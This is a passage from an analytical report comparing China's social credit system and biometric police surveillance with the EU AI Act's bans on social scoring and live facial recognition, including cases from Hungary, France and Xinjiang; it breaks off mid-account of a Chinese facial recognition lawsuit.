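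Policy documents have filled the gap. On 14 March 2025 the NDRC and the central bank issued a catalogue of the information that agencies may record and a list of the punishments they may impose, both valid for two years under the notice *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025). The explanatory note to the catalogue, *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), names 13 kinds of information, from court judgments to professional qualifications. Public bodies may put nothing else in a credit record unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. Such a limit on the state is unusual compared with Chinese AI rules, which mostly bind companies. However, the Party and the State Council can easily widen what may be recorded, because they don't need to pass a law to do so.

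A week later the central offices of the Party and the State Council issued general guidelines, *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025). They describe social credit as a basic institution of the market economy and call for uniform rules, lawful and reasonable penalties, and closer integration of public and commercial credit information. The guidelines also cover government agencies. If an agency breaks its promises in procurement or to investors, the breach is to be recorded and the agency may lose access to state funds.

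The NDRC's rules on credit repair followed, in force since 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* sets out their three levels of severity:

| Level | Examples | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, small fines | Up to 3 months, or not at all |
| General | Large fines, confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, a place on a list of seriously dishonest entities | 1 to 3 years |

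A company can apply for removal after the minimum period if it has corrected the violation and publicly promised to comply. The operator of the Credit China website must answer within ten working days, or twenty if the case is complex. If the company submits false documents, it receives a new entry that stays up for three years. If an authority has its own classification, that classification takes precedence. The market regulator, for example, had already issued separate credit repair rules, *市场监督管理信用修复管理办法* (2025), which took effect in December 2025.

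Repair is now common. In Beijing alone, 285,000 businesses had their records repaired in the first half of 2026, according to a CCTV News report, *企业失信怎么补救？北京这项工作上半年惠及28.5万户经营主体* (2026). Some only had to file a missing annual report, after which the software removed the flag. The *Economic Daily* says that the historical record remains after repair and only its status changes, from unrepaired to repaired.

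These rules soften the consequences of a bad record, but two other measures extend the system. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office released a plan for rating enterprises. Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) summarises its aim as merging official and commercial ratings into one comprehensive evaluation. If that happens, companies will have something close to the single score that foreigners imagined for citizens. The second measure is the financial regulator's blacklist of severe financial violators, in force since 1 October 2026. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports that violators stay on the list for three years. The regulator has also given them a right to be heard and a way to repair their records.

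The most worrying proposal for individuals is a draft law on cybercrime that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published on 31 January 2026. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) notes that Article 62 would let the authorities record violations in people's personal credit files. Article 57 would let the police blacklist people from basic services, such as getting a SIM card, with no clear procedure for getting off the list. The draft's offences include "disseminating false information" and disrupting "online order", terms broad enough to cover ordinary criticism of the government.

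### What Chinese citizens say about it

Surveys have found strong public support for social credit systems in China. In the most cited, published in 2019 as *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users online in early 2018. Eighty per cent approved of the systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was stronger among richer, better educated and urban respondents, who might be expected to care most about privacy. Kostka explains that they saw the systems as a way to deal with fraud and weak law enforcement, and enjoyed the benefits.

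An internet sample leaves out people who are not online, who tend to be older, poorer and more rural. It is also unclear what respondents were approving of. Most used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and few said they belonged to a government one, so they may have been approving of benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit, and not of the defaulter list.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether people approve of the system because they have not heard about its repressive uses. They ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Students who read about the system's potential for repression supported it significantly less than those who did not. Reading about its benefits for social order made no difference, perhaps because the students had already heard that message. In a separate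 national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about the system from state media were more supportive. College students are not typical citizens, but the result suggests that approval depends a good deal on what the state lets people know.

Respondents may also hide their views. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) measured this for support of the Chinese government, using list experiments. Each respondent says only how many statements on a list are true for them, not which ones. Some respondents receive a list with an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Direct questions overstated support by roughly 25 percentage points compared with these estimates. If answers about social credit were overstated by as much, a clear majority of Kostka's respondents would still approve, but approval would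 no longer look nearly unanimous.

People can like the system and still fear being blacklisted. MERICS cites a *China Youth Daily* poll in which 83.9 per cent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. MERICS doesn't give the poll's sample size or method, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the fear is reasonable in a system with thousands of rules and dozens of lists.

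### The components against Article 5(1)(c)

The AI Act does not apply to Chinese agencies acting in China, so the table covers the hypothetical case of an authority or company in the European Union doing the same thing.

| Component | Is a person scored? | Is AI used? | Is the penalty in an unrelated context? | Is it proportionate? | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank's credit records | The database records repayments; lenders may score them | Not needed for the record; possible in lenders' models | No, if used for lending | Usually | Allowed |
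| Company ratings | Mostly companies, not people | Mostly grades from set indicators | Sometimes: tax conduct affects loans and tenders | Varies | Mostly outside the ban |
| Agency blacklists with joint punishment | Labelled, not scored; some lists include managers | Little sign of it; officials decide | Often | Varies widely | Outside without AI; otherwise often at risk |
| Courts' defaulter list | Labelled for one unpaid judgment | No; a court decides | Partly | Doubtful for small debts | Outside without AI |
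| Rongcheng's original points | Yes, over time | Little sign of it; officials' records | Yes | Doubtful for trivial conduct | Probably banned if AI produced the score |
| Voluntary city points | Yes, those who join | Little or none | Small rewards only | Generally | Allowed |
| Sesame Credit | Yes, over time | Probably | Depends on who uses the score | Depends on the use | Allowed for deposits; at risk elsewhere |
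| Credit-file entries under the draft cybercrime law | Recorded for an offence | None required | Likely, if others act on the file | Doubtful for speech | Outside without AI |

For most rows in the table, the result depends on whether the system uses AI. MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects. Officials often worked with Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat, and for various blacklists only 10 to 25 per cent of the records reached the central databases. Those findings date from 2021, and agencies have automated more since. But the Act's recitals exclude from its definition of AI software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. This probably describes a booking system that refuses a ticket to anyone on a list, or Beijing's automatic repairs.

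The defaulter list also fits the idea of a score badly. The shop owner is on it because of one judgment, which probably does not meet the ban's requirement that people be evaluated over a period of time. Her penalties are harder to assess. A Chinese court could tie the flight ban to her debt by arguing that she would be spending money she owes to her supplier. This argument works for luxury hotels and reasonably well for flights, but not for a civil service job, which would help her pay. Some public schools went further and refused places to the children of listed debtors, although the children owe nothing and the court rules do not include this penalty.

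Penalties are often disproportionate. MERICS found companies that had failed to pay small fines, in one case 600 yuan, on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of billions. In Wuhan, a court stopped people from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, about $86. A European court would easily find that travel ban disproportionate, but it would apply the proportionality test only if an AI system had played an important role in the decision.

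Rongcheng's original scheme is the best match for the ban. It rated people over time, combined traffic offences and volunteering in one score, and tied that score to unrelated benefits such as heating discounts. It resembles the Commission's example of a municipality that rates its residents' trustworthiness, though Rongcheng relied more on rewards. But the Commission's example assumes the use of AI, which the Chinese pilot largely lacked. Officials compiled the points from documents, and if they merely added them up, the AI Act would not prohibit the scheme.

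Sesame Credit, by contrast, probably uses a statistical model to produce its score, but the consequences are mostly mild. A shop that waives a deposit for customers with high scores is much like the Commission's example of an online shop that offers faster refunds. An employer or landlord who rejected people for a low score would be in a much weaker legal position, particularly since the score draws on those people's contacts.

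### What the popular picture gets wrong, and what it gets right

China's social credit system mainly targets companies, and the idea that it gives every citizen a single AI-generated score is wrong about both the score and the technology. Few people face its harshest measures. In the 28 model cities, blacklisted people and companies together amounted to 0.5 per cent of the population. The system does not generally track political opinions, which policing platforms monitor with far more advanced technology.

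Critics of social credit have a stronger case if they object to joint punishment rather than to an algorithm. Joint punishment rests on the principle that a failure in one part of life should have consequences in all the others, which the European context test is meant to prevent. The Chinese authorities have kept this principle, though they have made the penalties more consistent, shortened many of them and published lists of what is permitted.

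The system mostly enforces existing law, but that offers little protection because the law includes censorship rules. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. No score was involved, and the parents' "dishonesty" was their opposition to a policy. The draft cybercrime law could make such cases more common. A police officer who decided that a post was a rumour could have the offence recorded in its author's credit file, where a bank or employer might later find it. A European official who did the same would not breach Article 5(1)(c) if every step were taken by hand. The post's author would have to rely on data protection law and the right to free expression.

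## Live facial recognition by police: the ban, its exceptions and its gaps

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time, except in three groups of situations. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions. In December 2023 its negotiators gave that up and agreed that police could use the technology to find certain victims, prevent terrorism and search for people suspected of serious crimes, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Six paragraphs following the ban set out how a member state may depart from it.

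### From the camera to the alert

A live facial recognition system films people as they pass and picks out their faces. It turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that represents features such as the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose. It then compares this template with those in a reference database, which for the police is usually a watchlist of people they are looking for. If the similarity between two templates exceeds a threshold that the operator has set, the system sends an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

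An alert means only that the software rated two faces as similar. With a lower similarity threshold, the system misses fewer wanted people but flags more strangers. At any threshold, it has to process the face of everyone who walks past, and almost none of them are on the police watchlist.

At a passport gate, by contrast, the traveller stops in front of a camera, and the gate compares their face with the single photograph in the passport. The AI Act calls this biometric verification, because it only checks whether people are who they claim to be, and the ban does not cover it.

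Some systems that search a whole database also fall outside the ban, because remote biometric identification (RBI) covers only systems that identify people without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a power plant door that opens if a face matches someone on a list of authorised staff. The employee deliberately steps up to the camera, so the identification is not remote. The same applies to a metro gate that accepts faces as tickets. Identification by cameras on the station ceiling is remote, even if a sign tells passengers about them, because being informed is not active involvement.

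The Commission takes this reasoning rather far in one example, where the camera system at the entrance to a nuclear plant refuses someone access, then checks their face against a terrorist watchlist. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the person chose to approach the camera. But the person approached it to be let in, and Recital 15 of the Act exempts systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm identity for access. Searching for terrorists is a second purpose, so a court might well disagree.

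### The five conditions of the ban

The ban applies only when someone uses a real-time remote biometric identification system for law enforcement in a place open to the public.

Remote biometric identification can rely on a person's voice, gait or way of typing as well as their face. The European Commission says that following a suspect from camera to camera can count as identification, and that an officer's body camera counts as remote if it indiscriminately films a demonstration of hundreds of people.

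Because the second condition is use, the ban does not cover anything that happens before a search. Companies may sell live facial recognition to the police, and the police may install it. In one of the Commission's examples, a city's police put up cameras capable of facial recognition at places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The police breach Article 5 only when they use the cameras to identify people indiscriminately, not when they install them. A force can therefore build a complete network in advance, and the public then depends on the rules about when the force may switch on identification.

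Identification is real-time if the system captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people "without a significant delay". Short delays still count as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. In the Commission's example, a system that screens all visitors as they arrive at a concert performs real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). If cameras only record the visitors, and the footage is run through an identification system after the concert to find the person responsible for an incident, it is post RBI.

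The Act does not specify how long a significant delay is. According to the Commission, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. This rule is sensible for most cases, but it does not settle whether a shorter delay is significant. If police searched the recording while the audience was still in the building, they could act on the result almost as if the search had been live. The Commission also says only that the ban "may" apply, depending on the circumstances, when an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database.

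A place is publicly accessible, whoever owns it, if an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket or must be over a certain age. Shops, stadiums, trains and doctors' offices qualify, but prisons, border checkpoints and workplaces that require a badge do not. An airport's halls are publicly accessible, but its passport control area is not. The ban does not apply to websites and chat rooms because they are not physical places.

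Law enforcement means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences and protecting public security. The ban also binds private bodies that act on behalf of the police, such as a transport company or a sports federation. Under the Commission's test, a body acts on behalf of the police only if they have delegated a task to it or asked for its help in a specific case, and they instruct it on all major aspects and supervise the work.

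### Victims, threats and suspects

Police may use real-time RBI if it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives. The exception for victims covers targeted searches for people who have been abducted, trafficked or sexually exploited, and searches for missing persons. In the European Commission's example, someone has kidnapped a child, and there are concrete indications that the kidnapper will take the child elsewhere by car. The police may use live facial recognition to search for the child, but they must define the area and duration of the search.

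Cases of missing adults are more complicated, because adults have a right to disappear. The Commission mentions a suicide note, a mental illness or a departure without any belongings as reasons for the police to start looking. In some member states, such searches are an administrative matter, with no suspicion of a crime. Article 5(1)(h) then does not apply, and data protection law determines whether the authorities may use RBI.

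The exception for threats covers a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. It also covers a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, which need only be foreseeable. The Commission gives the example of a former student planning a deadly attack on his old university, where the police know his target and weapons and that the attack is imminent. An attack on a power station or a water supply can also qualify if people's lives depend on it.

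The exception for suspects covers only the 16 kinds of offence listed in Annex II of the Act, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. In one of the Commission's examples, police investigating a series of burglaries make a composite picture of the suspect from witness statements and use live facial recognition only in the affected neighbourhood and only for a weekend. The search is illegal despite these limits, because burglary is not in Annex II.

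Even when the offence is on the list, police must also be looking for a particular person. Article 5(2) allows real-time RBI only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Suppose police scan everyone entering a city festival against a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking. The Commission says this is illegal if they merely hope that some wanted person will turn up. They may do it if they have a photograph of a particular man, a European Arrest Warrant against him for drug trafficking, and reasons to believe he will attend.

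This requirement fits the exception for threats less well. Police who expect an attack often do not know who will carry it out. The Commission says they need not know the attacker's name if they have a database of the terrorist group's members. In another of its examples, police use RBI to identify a man running around a park with a knife, but the Commission does not explain which database they would search. If he is not in the database, the system cannot identify him, though it might help police follow him.

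Verfassungsblog, an academic blog on constitutional law, published a criticism of the word "targeted". Police law normally distinguishes suspects, victims and witnesses, and sets criteria for treating someone as a suspect. The Act sets no such criteria for "targeted" people, so it may legitimise live searches for people who are not formally under investigation. The Commission's interpretation reduces this risk because it requires police to have reasons to link the person to one of the three objectives. However, the Guidelines are not binding, so much depends on the authority that approves each search.

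### What a lawful search requires

Even under the exceptions, the police may use real-time RBI only if their member state has passed a law that permits it, and a member state may decide not to. The law must specify which of the three objectives and which offences it covers, and how the police request permission. It may be stricter than the AI Act but not more permissive. The government must notify the European Commission of the law within 30 days of its adoption. According to the Commission, a law may be unenforceable in court if the government misses this deadline.

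Suppose the child disappears in a country that has such a law. The police should already have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which they must complete before they first deploy the system. In it they describe the technology, the reference database and the purposes of use, and assess the risks to the people they search for, the people whose data are in the database, and passers-by. They must also explain how officers will check the system's results and how people can complain about a mistake.

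The police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency they can register it afterwards. The Commission suggests that a delay of 24 hours might be reasonable in the case of an active shooter.

Next, the police need permission from a court or an independent administrative authority for each search, not just a general permit for the camera network. The court or authority must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and the people it covers are limited to what is strictly necessary. The Commission says the area should not normally be a whole city. It also doubts that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation can give permission, because the CJEU ruled in *Prokuratuur* (2021) that a prosecutor involved in an investigation was not independent enough to authorise access to data.

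If an emergency such as a kidnapping leaves the police no time to get permission first, they may start using live facial recognition at once but must request permission within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results. The Commission says this includes any watchlist the police built for the search. But it also suggests that a trustee may keep the data while the police challenge the refusal. This is practical, but hard to reconcile with Article 5(3), which requires the data to be "immediately discarded and deleted".

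If the system then reports a match, police may not arrest the supposed kidnapper on that basis alone. Article 5(3) prohibits any decision based solely on the system's output if it has an adverse legal effect. Article 14 has a stricter rule requiring at least two qualified people to confirm an identification separately, but it applies only from December 2027 because it is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

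After the search, the police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. These authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes an annual report based on combined figures. The public will learn how many requests the courts approved, but probably not where the cameras were, because the Commission says it may have to leave out such details to protect investigations.

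### One shoplifter, four searches

Article 5(1)(h) restricts facial recognition only when law enforcement authorities use it in real time for law enforcement purposes. The European Commission's shoplifting examples show how much the legal outcome depends on these conditions. The table adds a search of recorded footage, whose outcome follows from the same rules.

| Who looks for the shoplifter | How | Does the ban apply? | What other law applies |
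|---|---|---|---|
| The police | Live | Yes, and no exception covers shoplifting | Data protection law for police |
| A shopping mall, on behalf of the police | Live | Yes, because the mall is doing police work | Data protection law |
| A shopping mall, on its own behalf | Live | No, because this is not law enforcement | GDPR; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The police | In recorded footage | No, because this is post RBI | Data protection law for police; high-risk duties from December 2027 |

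The cameras, watchlist and alert could be identical in the second and third rows, so a mall customer would not notice any difference. It also seems that a mall could run its own system and call the police after every alert without breaching Article 5, as long as the police had not asked it to and did not direct it.

The mall's system may still be illegal under the GDPR, which generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or another exception applies, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Commission lists several cases in which this prohibition stopped live facial recognition. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that it could not use the technology against shoplifters. In 2020 a court in Marseille ruled against a trial at the entrances of two French high schools because badges would have served the same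 purpose less intrusively. French and Spanish authorities objected to facial recognition at football stadiums.

For private users, data protection law can be about as strict as the ban, and in one respect stricter, since preventing theft was not a good enough reason. But it is less predictable, because a national legislature can create a new legal basis in the public interest and each case depends on necessity and proportionality. The AI Act also lets member states go further. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, notes that a state could extend the ban on live identification to companies and to public bodies other than the police.

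### Searches of recorded footage

The larger gap is post-remote biometric identification (post RBI), because the police themselves can use it. The AI Act classifies it as high-risk and sets special conditions on its use in Article 26(10).

| | Real-time RBI by police | Post RBI by police |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banned outside the exceptions | Allowed under conditions |
| Offences for which police may seek a suspect | Those in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
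| Who gives permission | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
| Permission after the search has begun | Only in urgent cases, requested within 24 hours | Requested within 48 hours |
| Searches without permission | None | First identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence |
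| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification is important because police often use facial recognition on recordings to put a name to an unknown face, such as that of a man filmed breaking a window. They appear to need no permission for such a search. Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a particular missing person. It also forbids decisions based solely on a match, and requires the police to document each use and report every year.

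Article 26(10) does not apply yet. The European Commission expected it to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amended Article 113, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, delays it to December 2027 along with the other Annex III duties. Police forces that have a system by then will usually have until August 2030 to comply, like other public authorities.

EDRi argues that post RBI by police is in effect banned until member states update their national laws to meet the AI Act's conditions. This is hard to find in the Act's text. Article 5(5) requires a national law for real-time RBI, but Article 26(10), which covers post RBI, does not. The requirement for a legal basis comes from the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), the EU's data protection law for police, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Some countries had such rules long before the AI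 Act. The Commission mentions a French criminal records database, created by decree in 2012, in which police can search for a suspect's face.

In the Commission's most troubling example, organising a demonstration without three days' notice is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. After such a protest, the police compare street camera footage with photographs on social media to find the organiser. The AI Act does not prohibit this search after the fact, but a live search for the same person would be illegal because the offence is not in Annex II and the maximum sentence is too short.

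A footnote adds that it is "questionable" whether such a search is strictly necessary, as the LED requires. The example is based on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him. The court accepted that detecting crime can be a legitimate aim, but considered the technology disproportionate when there was no danger to public order or transport safety. The protester in the Commission's example would therefore have a strong case, but only under human rights and data protection law.

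### National laws that use the exceptions

The German state of Hesse was among the first to use the exceptions. It amended its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition in the district around the main station. With a judge's order, they may search for particular people, such as missing persons, victims of abduction or trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. In 2025, Sweden's government proposed a law on real-time facial recognition by police.

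Where no such law exists, the ban applies without exceptions. Czech police switched off a live facial recognition system at Prague airport in August 2025, after about seven years of use. Denmark's opt-out from EU police cooperation exempts it from point (h). Ireland has a similar but partial exemption.

The exceptions are still largely untested, and some countries also lack basic rules on police use of biometric data. According to Verfassungsblog, Italy and the Netherlands are among the states that had copied the Law Enforcement Directive's general rule on biometric data into national law without adding specific rules for the police. These states would have to write most of the necessary safeguards from scratch before their police could use an exception.

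### Hungary's Pride law and the meaning of "real-time"

Hungary posed the hardest test of the ban weeks after it took effect. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, passed amendments that allowed police to ban Pride marches and fine participants. The amendments relied on a 2021 child protection law that prohibited showing or promoting homosexuality to minors.

The amendments also let police use facial recognition for every infraction, including attending a banned march or jaywalking. Previously, police could use it only for infractions punishable by detention, according to Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups.

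Three organisations, including Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, asked the European Commission to open infringement proceedings. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports their argument that identifying protesters this way is real-time RBI and directly breaches Article 5. EDRi's *Legal analysis* reaches the same conclusion. The critics mainly object that the law gives the police broad powers to identify people remotely, with no technical or procedural safeguards. Police can connect directly to the state forensic institute's facial recognition system, and nothing in the law requires them to wait until a march is over.

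A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards (Euronews, 2025). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Euronews that facial recognition at the march would breach the GDPR in any case. The LED is the more obvious law for police work, but it sets a similarly high standard for biometric data.

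If the police had identified marchers while they were still in the street, the Hungarian law could hardly have made this lawful under the Act. Attending a march is not among the offences in Annex II, and the law did not contain the safeguards that the Act requires. The government might have argued that an infraction is not a crime under Hungarian law, so fining people for one is not "law enforcement". This defence would have been weak, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting public security, and EU courts do not simply accept a country's own label when deciding what counts as a criminal offence.

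But the police could have filmed the march, waited until everyone had gone home, and then searched the recordings and sent out fines. Liberties itself describes the expanded powers as based on video footage, often from demonstrations. Under the Commission's test, searching recordings afterwards is post RBI, and Article 26(10) did not yet apply. A fine that arrives two weeks later may deter people from marching as much as an officer at the next corner. The critics were right that the law permitted a prohibited practice, but the police could have achieved the same purpose without breaching Article 5.

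The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but the march took place anyway. The organisers estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). The police later said they would not fine the participants.

Orbán lost the election in April 2026. That month the CJEU also ruled that the child protection law violated EU law (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). The police did not ban the march in June 2026, but the rules were still in force. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that civil society groups had asked the new government to repeal them because the authorities could still use them to harass marchers.

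On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the provisions on homosexuality and gender identity from the child protection law. This takes away the main ground for banning Pride. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) describes changes only to that law and does not mention the facial recognition rules. Unless parliament has repealed those rules separately, police can still use the technology for any infraction. The next disputed protest could then raise the same question about what "real-time" means.

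### France's cameras that detect events

For the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris, a French law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to test software that analyses live camera footage for suspicious or dangerous events. The law forbade facial recognition and any use of biometric data. A decree listed eight types of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people who have fallen, vehicles going the wrong way and overly dense crowds.

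Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to such a system, even though it works live, in public places and for security purposes. The system fails the first condition because it reports that someone has left a bag on a platform but is not used to identify that person. For the same reason, it falls outside the high-risk category for remote biometric identification.

The European Commission treats following a person from camera to camera as a possible form of biometric identification. If an operator used software to find a bag's owner at other stations, recognising the owner's face or gait would count as remote biometric identification. Searching for a red jacket probably would not, because clothes are not biometric data, even though either search could lead the police to the same person.

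The French trial ran until March 2025, and an official evaluation found that the software performed unevenly. Parliament tried to extend the trial to 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension down in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it. The government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

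## Biometric surveillance in China and its legal limits

China has no counterpart to Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act. Its police can search crowds for faces without a court's permission, and no list of serious offences limits when they may do so. Chinese law does regulate facial recognition, and companies have lost lawsuits and paid fines under it, but those cases do not show how far the law restrains the police.

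### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The Ministry of Public Security alone oversees Skynet, the best-known network of police cameras, and the related programmes Safe Cities and Smart Cities. Sharp Eyes followed in 2015 to cover the countryside and connect rural cameras with urban ones. Its name alludes to a saying by Mao Zedong that praised citizens who spied on one another. Nine Party and state bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the policy document behind the programme, according to *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, part of an investigation by the Asia Society's online magazine ChinaFile. The government wanted cameras in all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020.

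Much of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from purchasing records. Chinese law requires agencies to publish their tenders, but the documents are scattered across web pages and often disappear quickly, as The New York Times found in *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022). ChinaFile collected about 76,000 notices, dating from June 2004 to May 2020, from police and other bodies responsible for monitoring public places. The notices that mention Sharp Eyes total more than 14.3 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion), according to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*. The actual figure is probably higher because the collection is incomplete.

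The notices also show what officials want from facial recognition. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* describes a town that planned to place facial recognition cameras where residents shop for groceries, take the bus or visit a doctor. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economic study of police purchases, cites an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system for at least 30 million people, roughly the province's entire population.

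A tender shows that officials wanted a system, but not whether it works. The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* concludes from ChinaFile's documents that the systems are extremely invasive but neither all-seeing nor fully integrated across the country.

Figures for the number of cameras are much less reliable than the spending records. The best-known comes from the market research firm IHS Markit, which forecast in 2019 that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, more than half of them in China. Such a forecast does not show how many cameras belong to the police or can recognise faces.

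Purchases are a better guide to the number of police cameras. In Beraja and colleagues' data, public security agencies bought an average of 2,118 high-resolution cameras per prefecture (the level of government below the province) each quarter. Across 344 prefectures, that would be nearly three million a year. If both figures are roughly right, most cameras in China belong to businesses, schools, housing compounds and other owners. Since April 2025, operators of camera systems in busy public places have had to report the number and type of their cameras to the police, who may now have a better count.

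### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, combined camera images with many other records in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2019, gives the most detailed account of the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app officers used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, they could see what officers had to do in the app, but not how the central system analysed its data.

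The platform received data from cameras, some with facial recognition, from checkpoints, and from devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations, and linked the data it collected to people's national identity numbers.

If a man drives his cousin's car through a checkpoint, the platform detects that he is not the registered owner and sends an officer an "investigative mission" with his name, identity number and phone number. The officer finds him and fills in a form on the app, which may include questions about his relatives, his bank account, his contacts abroad and whether he uses any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp. The officer also records whether he seems suspicious and needs further investigation. The authorities also used the system to generate lists of people for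 officials to consider detaining.

The platform also flagged people for ordinary behaviour, such as using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else or leaving their home area without police permission. The app treated avoiding the front door or rarely socialising with neighbours as suspicious. Some triggers were religious, such as donating to a mosque, but most applied to anyone, and the platform seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. However, the campaign it served targeted Turkic Muslims, and credible estimates put the number of people in its "political education" camps at up to one million.

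The technology was cruder than officials claimed. Much of the platform appeared to consist of simple if-then rules, and people did the laborious work. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households. Facial recognition in the app only checked a face against an identity photo or compared two documents. Much of the platform, like most of the social credit system, might therefore not count as AI under the AI Act, although it did enormous harm.

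Public evidence on the platform is old. The copy of the app dates from November 2017, and the police files that journalists and researchers have published since then mostly cover the late 2010s. This evidence does not show whether the platform still runs in this form, or whether software has taken over more of the officials' work, as Human Rights Watch thought it might. Human Rights Watch also found the same basic design in police systems elsewhere in China, so the methods could outlast the platform.

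### What the law asks of camera owners

Article 26 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), or PIPL, allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where they are necessary for public security. The owner must put up prominent signs and may use the images only for that purpose, unless people separately consent to another. A shop that films its customers to prevent theft may not use the recordings for marketing without such consent. PIPL also classes biometric data as sensitive, so a company needs a specific purpose, strict safeguards and, as a rule, separate consent.

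The article does not define "public security". The term restricts shops, because most of the ways they would want to use facial data have nothing to do with security, but it hardly restricts the police, whose job is to maintain public security.

The State Council added detailed rules for cameras in January 2025, which took effect on 1 April. *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the text. Local governments build the camera systems on main roads and squares, while shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations build their own. Nobody else may install cameras in these places, and nobody may install them in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that does so loses the equipment and pays a fine of up to 20,000 yuan (about $2,760).

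Operators must keep recordings for at least 30 days, and then delete those that have served their purpose. The police can therefore expect to find a month of footage in every shopping centre. Article 20 lets state bodies view and take recordings for law enforcement, emergencies and other statutory duties, if they follow legal procedures and take no more than the duty requires. The regulations cover collecting, transmitting, displaying and storing images, but do not specify when the police may search those images for a face.

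### Guo Bing and the wildlife park

Guo Bing, a law professor, brought China's first lawsuit over facial recognition when he sued Hangzhou Safari Park. He and his wife had bought annual passes in April 2019, and the park had taken their photographs and fingerprints. Six months later the park replaced its fingerprint readers with facial recognition and told Guo that he could not enter without registering his face.

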